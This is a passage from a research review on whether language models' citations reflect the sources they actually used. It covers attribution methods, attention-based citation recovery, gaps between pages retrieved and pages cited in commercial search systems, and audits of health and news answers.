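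Two examples show how Zephyr's own citations can differ from MIRAGE's. Asked how a library book's bar code sets off an alarm, Zephyr wrote that staff "desensitize" a book when someone borrows it. Document 1 says this, and MIRAGE traced the sentence to it, but Zephyr cited nothing. Zephyr also wrote that entering a code on a keypad prevents false alarms and cited document 3, which says only that the code stops a siren that has already gone off. The entailment checker accepted this citation, but MIRAGE found no source for the sentence.

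Qi and colleagues count the second case as a success for MIRAGE because the document doesn't support the sentence. But the document could still have influenced it. A question about library books gives little reason to mention a keypad, and document 3 mentions one, so the model may well have taken the idea from there and garbled it. The influence could have been too weak to pass the threshold in step 1. That step also detects only tokens whose predictions change when the documents are removed, so it can miss a passage whose content the model had already learned.

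Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, begin with a removal test. They delete one sentence *cᵢ* from the context *C* and measure how much the model's predictions change for every token *rⱼ* of its answer to question *Q*:

score of *cᵢ* = sum over *j* of JSD( *P*(*rⱼ* | *C*, *Q*), *P*(*rⱼ* | *C* without *cᵢ*, *Q*) )

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when they have nothing in common. It takes into account every token the model might have written, whereas a leave-one-out score uses only the one it chose. On three question sets, the sentence with the highest JSD score matched the sentence marked as evidence about 10.7% more often, on average, than with earlier methods, including ContextCite.

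Li and colleagues then applied the same measure inside the model. They removed the most important sentence and recorded how much the output of each attention head and MLP changed. The heads that responded most were mainly in the higher layers, and disabling high-scoring components reduced the method's accuracy more than disabling low-scoring ones. These results come from Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models, so they can't be compared directly with the citing sites in Llama. Li and colleagues also scored the method against annotated evidence and didn't prompt the models for citations, so the results don't show whether the traced sentences match those a model would cite.

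In one of their examples, Qwen2-7B had to give the birth date of the person who was part of Ratata, a Swedish pop group. The sentence with Mauro Scocco's birth date scored 18.64, while the sentence naming him as the group's singer scored 0.11. Li and colleagues suggest that such rankings can help trace a model's reasoning, but a gap this wide would lead most readers to dismiss the second sentence. The model may still have needed the link between Scocco and Ratata. Another sentence, about his career "after Ratata", also supplies that link, so removing only one of them changes little.

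The same problem affects their proposal to label an answer "no evidence passage was used", or warn the user, when every sentence scores close to zero. Two passages that state the same fact would produce the same low scores. The published scores also can't be in bits, the unit the proposed threshold uses, because a total can't exceed one bit per token and the answer "Amos and Wilfrid Ayre" has a score of 41.86.

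### Evidence that gets attention but no citation

Citention, the repair method from Buchmann and Gurevych, reads the model's attention as a second set of citations. For each attention head *d*, it adds up the attention that the tokens of the answer pay to a document and divides by the length of the answer. It then combines the heads:

score of a document = sum over *d* of *θ_d* × (attention from the answer to the document in head *d*)

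The researchers tried three ways of setting the weights *θ_d*. ICR gives every head the same weight. QR uses only the 16 or 32 heads that best picked out relevant documents in training examples. AT2 learns weights that predict how much removing a document would change the probability of the answer.

They tested these weights on two datasets that they hadn't used to train them, QASPER (questions about scientific papers) and GovReport (summaries of government reports). They used an entailment checker to measure how many statements the cited text supported. The table compares the written citations with QR and also gives recall on the two CiteControl datasets that require several documents.

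| Model | Transfer: written | Transfer: attention | MuSiQue: written | MuSiQue: attention | NeoQA: written | NeoQA: attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.7 | 76.3 | 54.3 | 71.1 | 61.6 | 78.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.9 | 81.2 | 49.1 | 67.7 | 61.4 | 76.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.1 | 68.3 | 68.0 | 70.5 | 80.8 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.9 | 61.7 | 76.1 | 70.5 | 81.4 | 65.9 |

On the transfer datasets, attention beat the written citations for all six models tested, by at least 10% in relative terms and by 81% for Llama-3.3-70B. Part of the advantage is probably because the attention methods always pick two documents on these datasets, while a model may cite one or none.

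The results are weaker when an answer depends on several steps. For the two larger Qwen models, attention was much less accurate than the written citations on NeoQA, and it generally became less reliable for documents earlier in a chain of facts. It also performed poorly on yes-or-no questions, because a one-word answer gives the method very little information. On BoolQ-M, Qwen3-8B cited the right passage 99.8% of the time in writing, but QR found it only 44.1% of the time.

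A reasoning model's reasoning tokens also interfere with the method, which did better when Buchmann and Gurevych hid them. The search tool Dragon, which also takes the question as input, was better at finding the earlier documents in a chain. Combining all three sources of citations raised Qwen3-32B's recall on MuSiQue from 76.1 to 85.4.

Buchmann and Gurevych suggest that models "encode more than they generate", which seems right, at least for the Llama models. Even ICR, which needs no training, scored 75.6 on the transfer datasets for Llama-3.1-8B, against 52.7 for the citations the model wrote. The attention ICR uses comes from the answer's own tokens, so it can't be the result of a search for a matching passage after the answer was complete. That makes it better evidence than the attention Tang and colleagues recorded as models wrote their citations.

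Attention to a document doesn't prove that the model used it, since a head may respond to shared words that have no effect on the answer. However, AT2's weights come from the effects of removing documents, and it did about as well as QR on the transfer datasets (76.4 for Llama-3.1-8B), so the documents that attract attention probably overlap with those that influence the answer.

Van Dort and Heuss restored missing citations with a 20% increase. This result fits the same account, in which a model represents a document as relevant but falls just short of citing it. It is weaker evidence for that account, because the same kind of increase also led the model to cite more irrelevant documents.

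## Pages read and pages cited in deployed search and research systems

People who audit ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews can see the question, the answer, its links and sometimes a log of the pages the search returned. They can't inspect the model's activations, and they rarely control which pages the model receives. Most audits therefore count how many logged pages an answer cites, or check whether the cited pages support the answer.

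### The attribution gap

Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, analysed 13,929 answers from March and April 2025. The answers came from LMArena, where two models answer the same user's question, and covered 11 search models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. For each answer, the researchers calculated

attribution gap = number of relevant pages visited − number of those pages cited

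They excluded citations to pages that were missing from the log. The percentages below come from their counts.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Sonar (Perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median pages visited | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Median gap | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Answers with no page in the log | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no citation | 25% | 92% | 11% |

The paper also says that a typical Gemini or Sonar answer leaves about three relevant pages uncited. That figure is a regression estimate for a current-affairs question with five search results, half Sonar's usual number.

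Gemini's 92% may overstate how often users saw no source. Strauss and colleagues collected the answers through each company's API, the interface that lets other programs use a model, and counted only references in the text of the answer. According to *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), Google's API returns a separate list of the sources used, which an app could show users even when the text has no links.

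Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI removed uncited pages from GPT-4o's logs, which could explain why the model seems to cite nearly everything it reads. About 7% of its citations were to pages that the logs didn't list. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied chat histories donated by users and found that GPT-4o in ChatGPT cited only 17.5% of the pages its searches returned. The API version may have searched differently, but that figure is hard to reconcile with a gap of zero between pages read and pages cited, which makes the suspicion more plausible.

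Strauss and colleagues also compared pairs of answers to the same question. Each additional page a model visited compared with its opponent was associated with 0.19 to 0.45 additional citations, depending on the model. Versions of Sonar covered almost the whole range, which the researchers take as evidence that citation depends more on design choices than on technical limits.

The score doesn't describe one model alone, though, because it uses differences between two models, so the opponent's citing habits also affect it. For example, GPT-4o's logs list almost only cited pages, so one more page in its log should mean nearly one more citation, but its versions scored only about 0.25 to 0.43.

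### A page in the log may not have been used

Strauss and colleagues call the gap between pages read and pages cited "ecosystem exploitation", because publishers get neither credit nor visitors for pages the model read but didn't cite. They treat every logged page as relevant because they assume the provider has already filtered out irrelevant ones.

Suppose a system visits ten pages while researching the Orrin Bridge, an invented example, and cites five. Of the five uncited pages, three might repeat facts from the cited pages, one might be about a different bridge, and one might be where the model found the bridge's length. The gap between pages visited and pages cited is five, but the model used only one page without credit. If the log of visited pages is complete, the number of pages used without credit could be anywhere from zero to the size of the gap. It could be larger than the gap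 if the provider has removed entries from the log.

The gap between pages read and pages cited is also a poor target, because a system could reduce it to zero by citing every page it finds, including pages it never used.

Amani and colleagues came closer to measuring uncredited use by examining the content of uncited pages. They split each answer into claims and had a model check each claim against the source cited beside it, then the answer's other cited sources, and finally the uncited search results. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14% to 53% of claims were supported only by uncited results.

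This excludes pages unrelated to the answer, but it still measures whether a page supports the answer, not whether the model used it. A search that returns 40 pages will often include one that confirms a common fact, even if the model wrote the fact from memory. To check the judging model, three people labelled only 30 examples, all about cited pages. The model matched their majority verdict 93% of the time, but they agreed with one another only 78% of the time.

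The missing citations mainly make claims harder to check. In ChatGPT's answers, claims supported only by uncited results scored 3.33 out of 5 for factual accuracy, close to the 3.47 for claims supported by the citation beside them. Claims not supported by any of the pages scored 2.84.

### What newer logs show

Strauss and colleagues' figures describe systems from early 2025. Amani and colleagues studied more recent donated histories, which contain 171,264 conversations from 613 people. They also sent 1,000 of the ChatGPT prompts to newer models through APIs. The table gives the share of returned pages that the answers cited.

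| Company | Pages returned per answer (app) | Pages cited per answer (app) | Share cited (app) | Share cited (API) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28.4 | 4.0 | 13.3% | 10.6% |
| Anthropic | 16.6 | 3.5 | 19.9% | 39.7% |
| xAI | 40.7 | 0.7 | 1.8% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek | 14.4 | 4.9 | 34.1% | not available |

Newer ChatGPT models tend to cite a smaller share of what they find, with the share falling from 17.5% for GPT-4o to 6.0% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Across platforms, the number of citations changed much less over time than the number of search results, so a falling share doesn't necessarily mean that a system cites fewer sources.

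Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded the data that ChatGPT's website sends to the browser, which includes pages that never appear in the answer. Between March and July 2026, they asked GPT-5.5 Instant 80 questions, 20 times each. The model found about 23 main candidate pages per answer and cited 6.5. GPT-5.4 Thinking, on a smaller set of questions, found about 74 and cited 7.8. The citation counts include supporting pages attached to a cited source, so readers may see fewer links. By Strauss and colleagues' measure, GPT-5.4 Thinking would have a gap of roughly 66 pages per answer, but each answer is unlikely to have drawn on 66 uncredited sources.

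The search returned longer extracts from cited pages than from uncited ones. For GPT-5.5 Instant, 17% of the cited extracts had at least 500 characters, compared with 2% of the uncited ones. A longer extract gives the model more to use, but Jiang and colleagues caution that length may also reflect the type of source or its place in the results.

A model's API is a poor guide to what the consumer product cites. When Jiang and colleagues combined Google's results with all the pages that OpenAI's API returned over 20 runs, they recovered only 26% to 28% of the pages ChatGPT had cited. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, 19.8% of API answers had no citation, compared with 7.3% of answers from the consumer products. Through the API, GPT-5.4 mini cited 31 websites in the whole audit, while ChatGPT cited 641 in English alone.

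*What Drives AI Citations?* found that all 22,315 web addresses cited by an OpenAI model through the API were among its search results. That rules out one kind of unfaithful citation, where the model cites a source from memory that the system never retrieved, but it doesn't show that the model used the pages it cited.

### Research agents and search depth

Research agents run many searches and write a long report with citations. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models in this role. They checked whether each link worked, then had a language model judge whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. These are the results for eight of the models:

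| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

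For most models, links almost always lead to a working page on the right subject, but the page often doesn't support the sentence that cites it. Newer models didn't always do better. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5. Stronger models have since replaced most of the models tested.

The paper calls the last column factual accuracy, but a true claim fails the test if its cited page doesn't support it. The scoring also applies each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage. If a model writes two sentences of background from memory and then cites a source for only the third, both background sentences could therefore fail.

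The sample may be smaller than the 130 questions the paper mentions. The share of questions for which each model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one-thirtieth, so each model probably answered 30 questions, and some of the open models' scores come from only a few reports.

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that an agent could make. The table shows the share of citations that supported their claims.

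| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average drop was 42 percentage points as the number of calls increased from 2 to 150, while at least 92% of the cited pages were relevant at every depth. Onweller and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload. The result fits the earlier finding by Tang and colleagues that longer source texts can harm citations more than answers.

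But deeper research also changes what a report says. An agent that makes 150 calls may write about finer details, which are harder to support than the general statements it would make after two calls. An experimenter could isolate the effect of overload by giving the agent a fixed set of claims and varying only the number of pages it has to choose from.

### Accurate citations to weaker sources

A citation can support its claim and still point to a poor source. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured faithfulness and source suitability for 761,495 citations. They asked ten models from five providers 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, then downloaded the cited pages. A language model rated how faithfully each sentence reflected its source and classified the question's subject and the type of source. An expert-approved table gave each combination of subject and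 source type a suitability score. For example, a personal blog might be acceptable for a cooking question but not for a medical one.

Overall, 30.6% of the citations misrepresented their source and 27.1% were to an unsuitable type of source. Claude Haiku misrepresented only 12.3% of its sources, but 30.1% of all its sources were unsuitable. GPT-5 misrepresented 42.3% of its sources, but only 8.0% were unsuitable. GPT-5 cited official institutions much more often than Claude Haiku did, while nearly a third of Claude Haiku's citations were to blogs and social media.

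Seo and colleagues suggest that the search engine largely determines which sources a model can choose from, while the model has more influence on how accurately it represents them. A comparison of two Perplexity models supports this. The reasoning model misrepresented 18.0% of its sources, compared with 34.1% for the ordinary model, but the share of unsuitable sources differed by less than 2 percentage points. A model that represents its sources accurately could still cite weak ones because its search engine returned them.

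The published figures imply that about 6.6% of citations both use a weak source and misrepresent it. That is only slightly below the 8.3% or so expected if the two failures were unrelated, so the figures don't show that weak sources are much easier to represent accurately. The trade-off appears mainly between providers, and there are only five of them.

Seo and colleagues also calculate that differences between providers account for 88% to 96% of the variation in citation quality. This figure doesn't isolate the effect of the search engine, because models from one provider may also share training methods and default settings.

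The figures for unsuitable sources may be too low because the researchers could retrieve only 58% of the cited web addresses, and forums, which often count as weak sources, were especially likely to block retrieval. Even so, between 71% and 96% of each model's answers had at least one citation that misrepresented its source, cited an unsuitable type of source or cited a page whose purpose didn't fit the question.

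Asked about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and represented it accurately. Perplexity's and Google's models cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of those citations misrepresented the page. A reader would have had to open the links to tell the accurate citations from the inaccurate ones.

### Audits of health and news answers

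Google's AI Overviews put a generated answer above ordinary search results. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) collected overviews for 3,611 health questions in September 2026. After correcting for errors by their automatic checker, they estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. In one example, an overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages gave this advice.

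About 9% of the overviews had no sources. The share was 18% for high-risk questions, such as those about possible emergencies, and 6% for low-risk ones.

Agnoli and colleagues also scored the overviews against criteria written by doctors and found no relation between medical accuracy and how well the cited pages supported the statements. An overview can repeat its sources faithfully and still give wrong advice if the sources are wrong. It can also omit an important warning, which a check of individual statements won't detect.

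Answers can become more accurate while their sources support them less often. Working with the New York Times, the AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews on factual questions in October 2025 and February 2026. Correct answers rose from 85% to 91%, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews*. But The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the share of correct answers whose links didn't fully support them also rose, from 37% to 56%. This could be because a better model knows more answers without searching, or because it adds details that its sources don't contain.

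Studies disagree about the quality of the sources cited in overviews. Agnoli and colleagues found that cited pages did worse than the top five search results on four of six criteria, which included whether a page names its author and discloses conflicts of interest. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that the cited websites were more credible than those on the first page of results. Both findings could be right, because the studies used different searches, and one rated individual pages while the other rated whole websites.

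Answers to questions about the news have similar problems. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged more than 3,000 answers from AI assistants in June and July 2025, according to a BBC/EBU toolkit. EBU (2025), the European Broadcasting Union's summary of the study, reports that 31% of the answers had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini did worst, with significant problems of some kind in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

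*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that how often a chatbot cited sources didn't predict how accurate its answers were or how well its sources supported them. The study told six chatbots to cite their sources, and they did so in 85% to 98% of their answers.

### Whether readers check

Few readers open the cited sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found, using browsing data from a panel of users, that 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview led to a click on a cited source, while 15% of visits to pages without one led to a click on a search result. The true share for cited sources may be somewhat higher, because the study matched clicks only to the first three links in each overview. Some people who didn't click may have got what they needed from the overview.

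People asked to judge an answer's accuracy don't necessarily check its references. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) reports a small study that asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Most satisfaction scores were above 4 out of 5, even for systems with less accurate references.

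Checking everything would also take a lot of work. Answers from the four search engines in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) cited an average of 7 to 15 sources each.

Seo and colleagues cite *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), among other work, as evidence that more citations make an answer seem more credible whether or not they support it. The experiment randomly assigned people to see ChatGPT's answers with no citations, one or five. Of those shown citations, some saw links to web pages relevant to the answer, while others saw links taken from earlier participants' questions.

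This supports the assumption behind Wallat and colleagues' concern about misplaced trust. Even the suitable citations came from a web search that the researchers ran after ChatGPT had written its answer, so none of the citations could have been faithful, and participants had no way to tell. But the experiment didn't test whether people would trust a correct citation less if they knew the model hadn't used it.

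### What outside observers can't establish

A complete log would show whether the system retrieved a cited page. Auditors can read the page to check whether it supports the claim, provided it hasn't changed since the model saw it. Faithfulness also requires that the model made the claim partly because of the page, and neither check tests that.

A researcher studying an open model can at least remove a page and run the same input again, but this is usually impossible with a commercial product. Asking the question again starts a new search, which may return different pages. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, 44.5% of the pages that GPT-5.5 Instant found for a question appeared in only one of 20 runs. If the answer changes, the researcher can't tell which page was responsible. The model may also change. In two of their sessions, ChatGPT switched to a different model after 14 and 16 runs.

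An auditor without access to the model or full logs can't confirm that the log lists every page or find out how much of each page the model received. The auditor also can't tell whether a claim came from a cited page, an uncited page or the model's memory.

Strauss and colleagues want providers to publish a standard log of every page retrieved and its relevance score. This would make measurements of the attribution gap much more reliable and give publishers figures they could use to negotiate payment. But the relevance score is only the search software's estimate of how well a page matches the query, and doesn't measure whether the page affected the answer. To test that, auditors would need the exact text the model received and a way to rerun the same model with part of that text removed or changed.
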